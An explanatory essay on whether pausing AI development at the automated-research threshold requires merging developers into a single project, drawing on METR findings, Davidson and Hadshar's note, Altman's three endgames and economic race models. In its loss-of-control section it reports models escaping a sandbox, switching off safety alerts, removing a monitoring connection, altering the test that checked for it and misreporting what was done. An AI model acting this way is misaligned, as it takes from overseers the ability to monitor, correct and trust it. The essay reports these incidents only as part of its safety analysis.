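# Does Pausing AI at a Dangerous Threshold Require a Single Project?

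## What it means to pause at a capability threshold

A pause in AI development is a complete but temporary stop to increases in the capability of the most advanced AI models. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train such models. The frontier is the highest capability that anyone has reached so far. In late 2026, the leading American frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Over a single weekend in September, leaders at all four called for slower development, as Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published that month.

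According to Martin, none of the companies wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. One proposed answer is to replace the several developers with a single project, meaning one organisation (private, national or international) that does all frontier development in a country or in the world. The argument is that only a single project could stop when AI nears a dangerous capability. Whether that is right depends partly on what would have to stop, when, and how far behind everyone else is at that point.

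### Pausing, slowing down, and what has to stop

A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of capability gains without stopping them. The companies call it "pacing". Martin attributes their preference for it to a certain fatalism in the industry. If somebody is bound to invent the technology eventually, the reasoning goes, an indefinite pause isn't practical, and the realistic hope is to slow progress enough for safeguards to catch up. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. A month later, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not say when those tools should be used.

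Which activity stops also matters. A developer first trains a model, which takes enormous computing power ("compute"). Its staff then use the model, and the public may get access later. The developer can halt any one of these activities and continue the others.

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it for research. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. But Anthropic's researchers were already using it. In March, the company polled 130 of them, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but withholding the model from the public did not slow the research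 that leads to the next one.

Stopping training is a much stronger measure, but it also lets some AI research continue. Staff can still use existing models to develop better training methods and test them in small experiments, so the first large model trained after the stop benefits from what they learned. To prevent that, a developer would also have to restrict internal use, which is now extensive. About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). A full pause has to cover at least the training of more capable models. How much internal research it should also cover is a design choice that people who call for "a pause" often leave open.

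### Thresholds, and why automated research is the usual one

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions have been met. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability chosen in advance. Developers who reach it are supposed to stop or slow down until they meet certain conditions.

One example of a capability threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for handling more dangerous models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. The company must observe, or expect, overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the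 research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra judged from the evidence that week that the company had already crossed it. No single test can settle how fast capabilities are improving or why, which helps explain why thresholds are hard to set.

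Developers also worry about other abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of designing and training better AI systems, comes up most often because it changes how fast all the other abilities arrive. Each model speeds up the development of the next, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement (Anthropic uses the term only for the loop's end point, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help). OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that as developers approach systems capable of recursive self-improvement, it will be time to ask whether the whole field should slow down and study them. The reason given in the employees' statement is that capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

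If AI speeds up AI research, there can be less time to prepare for a dangerous capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability is four years away at today's pace and safety researchers need three years to prepare, which leaves them a year to spare. Now suppose that AI speeds up the research so that the first year's worth of progress takes twelve months, the second six months, the third three months, and the fourth six weeks. The capability then arrives in under two years, when the preparations are only a little over half done. Safety research might also speed up if AI helps with it equally, but nobody has shown that it would keep up.

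The loop might not keep accelerating. Anthropic's essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Anthropic has already run into this, since its agents now write code faster than people can review it. Chips or electricity could also run short, and more training might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Anthropic considers such a stall possible but unlikely, because none of the trends it can measure has slowed yet.

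### How close the threshold is in late 2026

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A small team spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The report's main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

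Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real research. METR's team tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at 80%, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot follow the reasoning behind that figure. They can see that unreleased models matter to the result, which means that anyone who watches only releases will see a threshold late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that on public models alone one could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

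A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, gives a rough model of why. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up:

growth in capability = growth in efficiency + growth in compute

If the left side doubles while compute grows as before, efficiency has to make up the whole difference, and so must grow more than twice as fast. Cotra puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, which is what the sum gives if compute had supplied between a third and a half of the earlier growth. She then widens the range to 2 to 3, because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments, and her model weights them equally:

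growth in efficiency ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments doesn't grow, labour must rise by the square of the factor, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so Cotra's guess for the increase needed today is around 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

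The weakest part of METR's 80% estimate is its assumption about experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become several times more productive has strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he accounts for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. But he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, while METR's team had internal data, so his figure is better treated as a reason to doubt the 80% than as a replacement for it. If he is right, limits on research compute would slow the loop more than METR's account suggests.

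Anthropic's own measure concerns who does the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 headings. Claude then examined how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

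A company's model grading its own contribution is an obvious problem. The number is also easy to mistake for a measure of speedup. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and didn't change the rest, the work as a whole would go only a third faster. The number's rapid rise since February is more informative than its level.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October.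 The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid delegating tasks that fail. In answer to a hypothetical question in the same study, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

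People still contribute mainly judgement about what to try next, and the evidence on models' ability to do this is thinner. In its June essay, Anthropic described a test on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. The proposals from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos, in April 2026, 64% of the time. So the models are getting better at catching mistakes, but on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, their proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time.

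By the strict test, AI does not yet do most of the work of building better AI, since Claude leads only about a quarter of that work at Anthropic. But Anthropic roughly meets the looser test in its own policy, which is a doubled pace with AI as the plausible cause. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's automation figures forward and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027. The trend he extends is very short, but anyone planning a pause at this threshold should probably assume that the time left is a matter of months.

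### The lead, and four forms of consolidation

How long a developer can pause before another passes it depends on its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose company A finishes a model in January, and company B, at its current pace, will have an equally good one in July. A's lead is six months, so if A makes no further progress, B catches up in July. If AI doubles B's pace from January onward, B catches up in April. A lead that looks comfortable at ordinary rates of progress can therefore shrink quickly near the threshold.

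Consolidation is any change that moves frontier development from several developers towards a single project. It can happen without a plan, when one company gets so far ahead that the others no longer count as frontier developers, though they keep training models and may catch up later. Companies can also merge, or pool their most advanced work in a joint venture, which puts researchers and compute under one management.

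The other two forms need governments. In a national project, a state brings the frontier work in its territory into one programme, either by taking it over or by directing a company that does it. Developers abroad stay outside the programme, so the world can still have several projects. In an international project, several states set up one organisation and share control of it, much as European governments do with the physics laboratory CERN. Such a project covers the world only if every state with frontier developers joins and either closes down their separate frontier work or hands it over to the project.

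Developers could instead remain separate and agree to a multilateral pause, in which several companies or states stop or slow together. According to Anthropic's essay, a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

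## The argument that only a single project can pause

The argument for a single project starts from doubt that competitors could ever agree on a multilateral pause and trust each other to keep it. It needs five claims, which people who make the argument seldom list separately:

1. Time spent at the threshold would make it safer to go past it.
2. Competing developers can't take that time, because the others would overtake whoever stopped.
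3. A single project could take it, because nobody would be close enough behind.
4. A single project would take it.
5. No arrangement that concentrates development less would secure the time as well.

The argument's first claim is about the value of the time a pause would provide, and if it is false, the other claims don't matter. Two more claims concern whether rivals are able to stop and whether a project without rivals would be able to. The argument often leaves out whether that project would be willing to stop. The last claim, about developers agreeing to stop together, depends on both ability and willingness, because they would need a way to check on each other and would have to want to keep their word.

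The claim that competitors can't pause is partly about incentives. Any company can halt its own training, but by itself it can't delay progress at the frontier for longer than its lead over the others. Companies know this, so they have little reason to try. Those incentives can change without the companies merging.

### What the time is worth

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that slower progress gives safety researchers more to work with at every stage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI gives way to the next in half the time. Researchers then have half as long to use that generation for safety work before a more dangerous one arrives. In symbols:

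total safety research = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + r₃t₃ + …

Here r is the amount of safety research per year that AI at a given level makes possible, and t is the number of years that level remains the best available. Doubling the speed of AI progress halves every t, and so halves the total amount of safety research.

The sum also shows why a pause might be worth more at a threshold than before it. If four levels of AI last a year each and support 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of safety research a year, an extra year at the first level adds one unit to the total of 15, while an extra year at the fourth adds eight. Advocates of racing often say that safety researchers need highly capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. If they are right, that supports pausing late rather than not pausing at all.

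These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that useful work at each level never runs out. Some of that work probably would run out, since nobody can study a behaviour that appears only in the next model. The developer also has to spend the time on safety rather than on better training methods.

Better testing can't replace the ability to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It compares the capability frontier, here meaning the level of capability a developer has reached, with the safety range, the highest level the developer can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier. Tests can show that the frontier is about to exceed the safety range, but that is of little use to a developer that can't stop. Much of current safety research consists of such tests, so much of its value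 depends on somebody being able to act on the results.

Some of the preparation is legal and diplomatic. Legislatures take time to pass laws, and the United States and China would take time to negotiate an agreement. More capable AI may help a little, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it can speed up these processes at will. A pause would therefore have some value even if AI-assisted safety research kept pace with everything else.

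None of this establishes how long a pause should last. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) is probably solvable, but not in three months. He proposes that nations remain separate but pause together once AI outperforms the top human experts. If he is right about the three months, a pause of a few weeks gains little, and a developer with close rivals may be unable to pause for longer.

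### Why good defences don't remove the need to stop

Some people think AI will help defenders more than attackers. Finding and fixing software flaws may be easier than exploiting them, and detecting a new pathogen may be easier than spreading one. If so, wide access to powerful AI would make the world safer, and a pause would mostly delay the defences.

That is a good reply to worries about misuse, where the danger comes from someone outside the company who has the model and intends harm. It is a much weaker reply to worries about loss of control, which can begin on the developer's own computers before anyone outside has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by a misaligned system and misuse of an aligned one as separate catastrophic risks. The two rest on different assumptions, so showing that one is manageable is little evidence that the other is.

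Small failures of this sort have already happened. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, in July 2026. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes two more cases from October. A researcher had told GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages on the company's chat system while it repaired an evaluation process. The model applied the instruction to safety alerts as well and switched them off. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring connection from a program, altered the test that checked for the monitoring, and then gave a user an inaccurate account of what it had done.

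OpenAI gave neither October incident its highest severity rating. It does not yet have a satisfactory explanation for them, and the models may have pursued their tasks too persistently. But both incidents happened during ordinary internal work, where a vaccine stockpile or a well-patched power grid offers no protection.

Strong defences would still help somewhat, because an escaped system would face them too. How much they help depends on whether the defenders have AI about as capable as that system. When AI is speeding up AI research, a developer's newest internal model may be well ahead of anything available to outsiders. So even if defence is easy, the argument for a pause still applies to training and internal use, though not to public release.

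### Whether rivals can stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual reasoning about rivals as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting and both end up worse off. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. The pay-offs show only the order of preference:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

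A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table understates the danger of a race, so they lower the pay-off when both developers race from 2 to 1. This makes the outcome worse but doesn't change either developer's choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 a developer gets by letting the other win. The choice changes only if a developer thinks a race between two is worse than letting the other win. They mention this possibility, since human extinction may well be worse than a rival's victory, but set it aside. It may not help much, because a developer that stops alone is still exposed to whatever the other builds, and so has a selfish reason to stop only if one racer is much safer than two.

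A better objection is that B's choice isn't fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that deterrence and offers of cooperation can make it less likely. They also question how much a developer loses by falling slightly behind. Very advanced AI may give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival with today's models but not over one a few months behind. If so, the 0 in the table is too low, and a developer could pause briefly without giving its rival that advantage. This may not reassure a company with shareholders, since customers can switch suppliers long before any rival has a decisive advantage.

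The behaviour of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fits the table fairly well. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A month later he told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. He may have meant both, since a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first.

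### One western project instead of several

The most useful analysis of how consolidation would affect racing is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They define centralisation as merging all the western projects or shutting down all but the leading one, and they expect either to require a large role for the US government. In practice, "western" means American, because they assume that no developer outside the United States and China is in contention.

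A single project would have no domestic competitors, but Davidson and Hadshar think this would reduce racing by less than one might expect. Teams inside the project might race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also push developers towards safety, because rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

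The lead over China limits how long the United States can pause. An American developer that is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one can stop alone for about two months before somebody passes it. If all the American developers merged into one project, it could stop for nine. Pooling their compute might also speed the project up and widen the lead. Davidson and Hadshar call this somewhat paradoxical, because going faster now would let the United States go more slowly later, between human-level and superintelligent AI, when they think a pause matters most. This is the strongest argument for a national project, but it holds only if the project keeps that lead after the merger.

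They give several reasons why it might not. China might centralise too, and might do so faster and more efficiently. In the example above, a Chinese effort that moved 50% faster would close the nine-month gap in six months. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer independent teams it might have fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A project that pauses while its weights are easy to steal could lose its lead through theft alone. Better security would count in favour of a single project, but Davidson and Hadshar can't tell whether it would outweigh China's stronger motive to steal.

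Another of their counter-effects is that if the government creates the project to build AGI before China does, its leaders may find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a national project would involve, likewise says that such a project would have to weigh how well it could control its systems against "an imperative for speed" when deciding what to build and when, because Chinese developers are genuine contenders. Consolidation could therefore give a project more time to stop but make it less likely to use that time.

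The chance of a pause is the chance that developers are able to stop multiplied by the chance that they would choose to stop if able. As a made-up example, a single project with a 90% chance of being able to stop and a 25% chance of choosing to would have a 22.5% chance of pausing. Separate developers with a 50% chance of being able to coordinate a pause and a 50% chance of going through with it would have a 25% chance. People who argue for a single project usually compare only the chances of being able to stop.

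Davidson and Hadshar are unsure whether centralising would increase or reduce racing between the United States and China, but their best guess is that it would intensify the race. They would reconsider if China lacked the compute to respond, or if the American merger went surprisingly smoothly. Their December 2024 piece, which they describe as a rough research note, is informed conjecture, and nobody has measured any of these effects.

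Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would leave fewer independent experts able to expose wrongdoing, and it would be closer to the government. It could also keep its best systems to itself, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control. A well-designed project would have checks, but these would be policies that a very powerful project might drop. So even if all five claims in the argument are true, a pause may not be worth the risk of concentrating power this way.

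### Replies to the analysis

The discussion beneath the note brings out considerations that it had left out or underplayed. One commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both safe and dangerous ones. More projects mean more draws. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, and the chances are independent, then

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

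where n is the number of projects. The result is 5% for one project, 14% for three and 26% for six. Competition may raise the 5% as well, but the total grows with the number of projects even if nobody cuts corners.

Davidson and Hadshar's side replies that more projects also mean more attempts at a solution. If one careful developer finds a reliable way to align its models and shares it, or produces convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, everybody benefits. If each has a 40% chance of success, five independent projects would produce at least one solution 92% of the time. The commenter doubts that companies would give valuable methods to competitors, and at the time companies had shared little safety research that was directly useful in products. Davidson and Hadshar's side concedes that a single good project may help most at present capability levels, and that a single bad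 one could matter more once AI is superhuman. This matters here because the pause comes at the point where the balance may shift. One of the pair later still preferred two projects to one, but also thought two were better than six.

Those who favour a single project also point out that if its researchers see an early sign that a model is scheming against them, they can study it before going further, without a competitor moving ahead. A regulator might force several companies to do the same, but the commenter who makes this point thinks that would be much harder, since most of the technical talent would remain in the companies. Another notes that stopping one project means persuading fewer people. The authors accept this, although the same commenter adds that a government with close control over several companies could stop them all at once.

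The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the note missed the most important effect, which is that centralisation itself would greatly slow capabilities progress. The thread's example is nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s before funding went mostly to one expensive reactor design and progress became very slow. Others reply that the materials and magnets weren't ready, so the difficulty may have caused the centralisation rather than the reverse. Davidson and Hadshar had treated bureaucracy as a disadvantage because it shrinks the lead over China, but it is a benefit to someone who wants time above all. However, bureaucracy also slows a project's safety work, and a project that reaches the threshold later may still not pause there.

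Other replies concern who would be in charge. One commenter expected the incoming Trump administration to choose somebody who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. Another observed that a government might centralise to make AI safe rather than to beat China, and that China might then respond differently. The authors agreed that this would make a difference but thought it much less likely. These disagreements are about the project a particular government would create, so no general argument about competition can settle them.

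### Altman's three paths

In mid-October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three paths to developing AI safely that people in the industry had discussed. The Information first reported his remarks in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, citing two people who knew what he had said. Two of the three paths lead to a single project.

One path is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what countries do with nuclear material. Developers would stay separate and submit to common safety rules. Altman favoured this path, according to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a detailed Chinese account of the report. It also fits OpenAI's position in *built for broad benefit* (June 2026), where the company supported an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed.

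Another path is a merger, which Altman called the "Demis plan". The main AI companies would combine, or do their research through one body, which would supply new models to the participating countries. The name refers to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an AI version of CERN about ten years ago. In July 2026 he made a much more modest proposal for a standards body, to which companies would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, according to 虎嗅网.

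A merger is attractive for the reason given in the argument above. With no rivals left, nobody has to fear being overtaken after braking, as 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) puts it. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an older version of the idea. The company promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it, if that project had compatible values and came close to AGI first.

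On the remaining path, which needs nobody's consent, one company reaches recursive self-improvement first, grows rich enough to cut everyone else off from computing power, and becomes the only developer. Altman described this as the company using its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI. He called it the "Eliezer plan" after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an action would have to be to stop others from building dangerous AI, but said he wasn't recommending it. Altman wasn't recommending the path either; he included it for completeness and told staff "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

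Altman, the head of a leading developer, preferred to keep the companies separate when a merger was among the options. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Altman has an interest in OpenAI's survival as a company, so his preference is weak evidence about which path is safer, but better evidence about which one the companies might accept.

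He also told staff that both the inspectorate and the merger need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI must decide within a year which path to promote. If automated research is months away, a decision on that schedule may come too late for either. The merger looks harder to arrange. Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market value of $2 trillion in October, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. Owners who could agree to pool companies of that size could presumably agree to a temporary stop, which would cost them less.

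One advantage of a merger over an agreement is that the parts of a single organisation answer to one management, while separate developers have to keep checking on each other for as long as a pause lasts. The claim that no looser arrangement would work as well therefore depends mostly on how hard verification is, but also on what counts as looser. One of Davidson and Hadshar's critics thinks that regulation strong enough to work would amount to centralisation, because somebody at the centre would decide who may train which models. Davidson and Hadshar use the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a model. Under their definition, several companies that need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model are still several projects, and that body could order a pause.

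A government can send inspectors to every developer in its own country, so the case for merging them is fairly weak. No government has that authority over both the United States and China, so one of the replies finds the case for a joint project between them stronger than the case for merging American companies. Davidson and Hadshar, though, think it very unlikely that the two governments would agree to one. Even a joint project would still need verification. Another commenter points out that either country could take what it learned to a secret project of its own, and that the only way to rule this out is to look for hidden data centres, as inspectors would also have to do under a pause between separate projects.

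## Mathematical models of when developers can afford to stop

How much time a merger or an agreement can gain depends on how far behind the rivals are, how fast they move and how soon anyone would notice a broken promise. Philosophers and economists have built models of these quantities. Most of the numbers in the models are invented or fitted to guesses, so the models can't predict what real companies will do, but they are useful for finding out which assumptions the argument for a single project depends on.

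### A race in which nobody can stop

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, μ. The team makes one choice, its level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow it down, so

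score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

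Take n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost:

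s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. When μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams take half of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

What the teams know about each other also matters, and in an unexpected direction. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

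| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it, so closer races are more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the large risks but seldom win. Extra teams can then lower the danger if capability matters enough to winning, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team. When teams know either all capabilities or none, including their own, an extra team always adds risk.

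Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But their model can't be evidence that a single project would be careful, because it assumes this. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would always choose full precautions. The model leaves out other reasons to hurry, such as impatience, ambition and pressure from a government.

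The model also leaves out stopping. Each team chooses once, so none can halt partway, watch what the others do and respond. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to take more precautions than they would choose while racing, but do not model such agreements.

### Races in which developers can stop and respond

Later models add some of this. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a game of many rounds. In each round, every team develops either safely or unsafely. Faster teams take a larger share of the market, but an unsafe team may lose its earnings if others find out.

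In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can stop developing their technology, but only permanently. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Every advance of the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this added risk ends when both have stopped.

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The frontier then stops advancing somewhere between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist would stop because the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the risk. The upper point is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival had just frozen its own progress. If a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same percentage regardless of the firm's own level, the two points are the same, and two competitors stop exactly where a monopolist would. Each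 firm is willing to stop because its rival will see that it has stopped and will then want to stop too.

That is a counterexample to the claim that competitors can't stop, but it depends on each firm learning quickly that the other has stopped, and on a good deal of trust between them. If firms learn this slowly, there are equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) where both race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks the other is likely to be a type that never stops, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium.

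The 2013 result that knowing more about rivals adds danger doesn't apply to this model. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making their only choice, whereas firms in this one learn what their rivals do and can react. Faster news still isn't always better, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

A pause that can end needs a different model. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can slow down, stop and resume whenever they like. A safety threshold, much like Carlsmith's safety range, rises at a steady speed g, where 1 is a firm's full speed. There is no risk while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. "Pacing" here means moving along the threshold at speed g. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the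 simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever the frontier is above the threshold:

| Risk above the threshold | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| λ between the two limits | Either both race or both pace |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing holds, and all-out racing does not |

The limits come from comparing growth with risk. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. When both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is worthwhile for both if the risk is smaller than that. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α of growth, so it slows down only if the risk is larger than that. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

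Between the limits, both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In this range, an agreement, or anything else that convinces each firm of the other's intentions, could achieve as much as a merger. Below the lower limit, an agreement would not help, and a merger would not help by itself, because racing earns the two firms more combined profit than pacing. An owner of both who cared only about profit would still race, so someone would have to make the owner care about harm to other people.

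Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. If outsiders see a firm's models only after a delay of L, a firm that cheats can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival reacts. With g = ½ and a delay of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. For some levels of risk, firms will keep pacing themselves only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay.

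### What a common rule gains

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a rule that binds everyone. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but the company bears only part of the risk that its speed creates.

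| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, best common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies, best common rule that adds at most a year | 30 months | 47% |

If only one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

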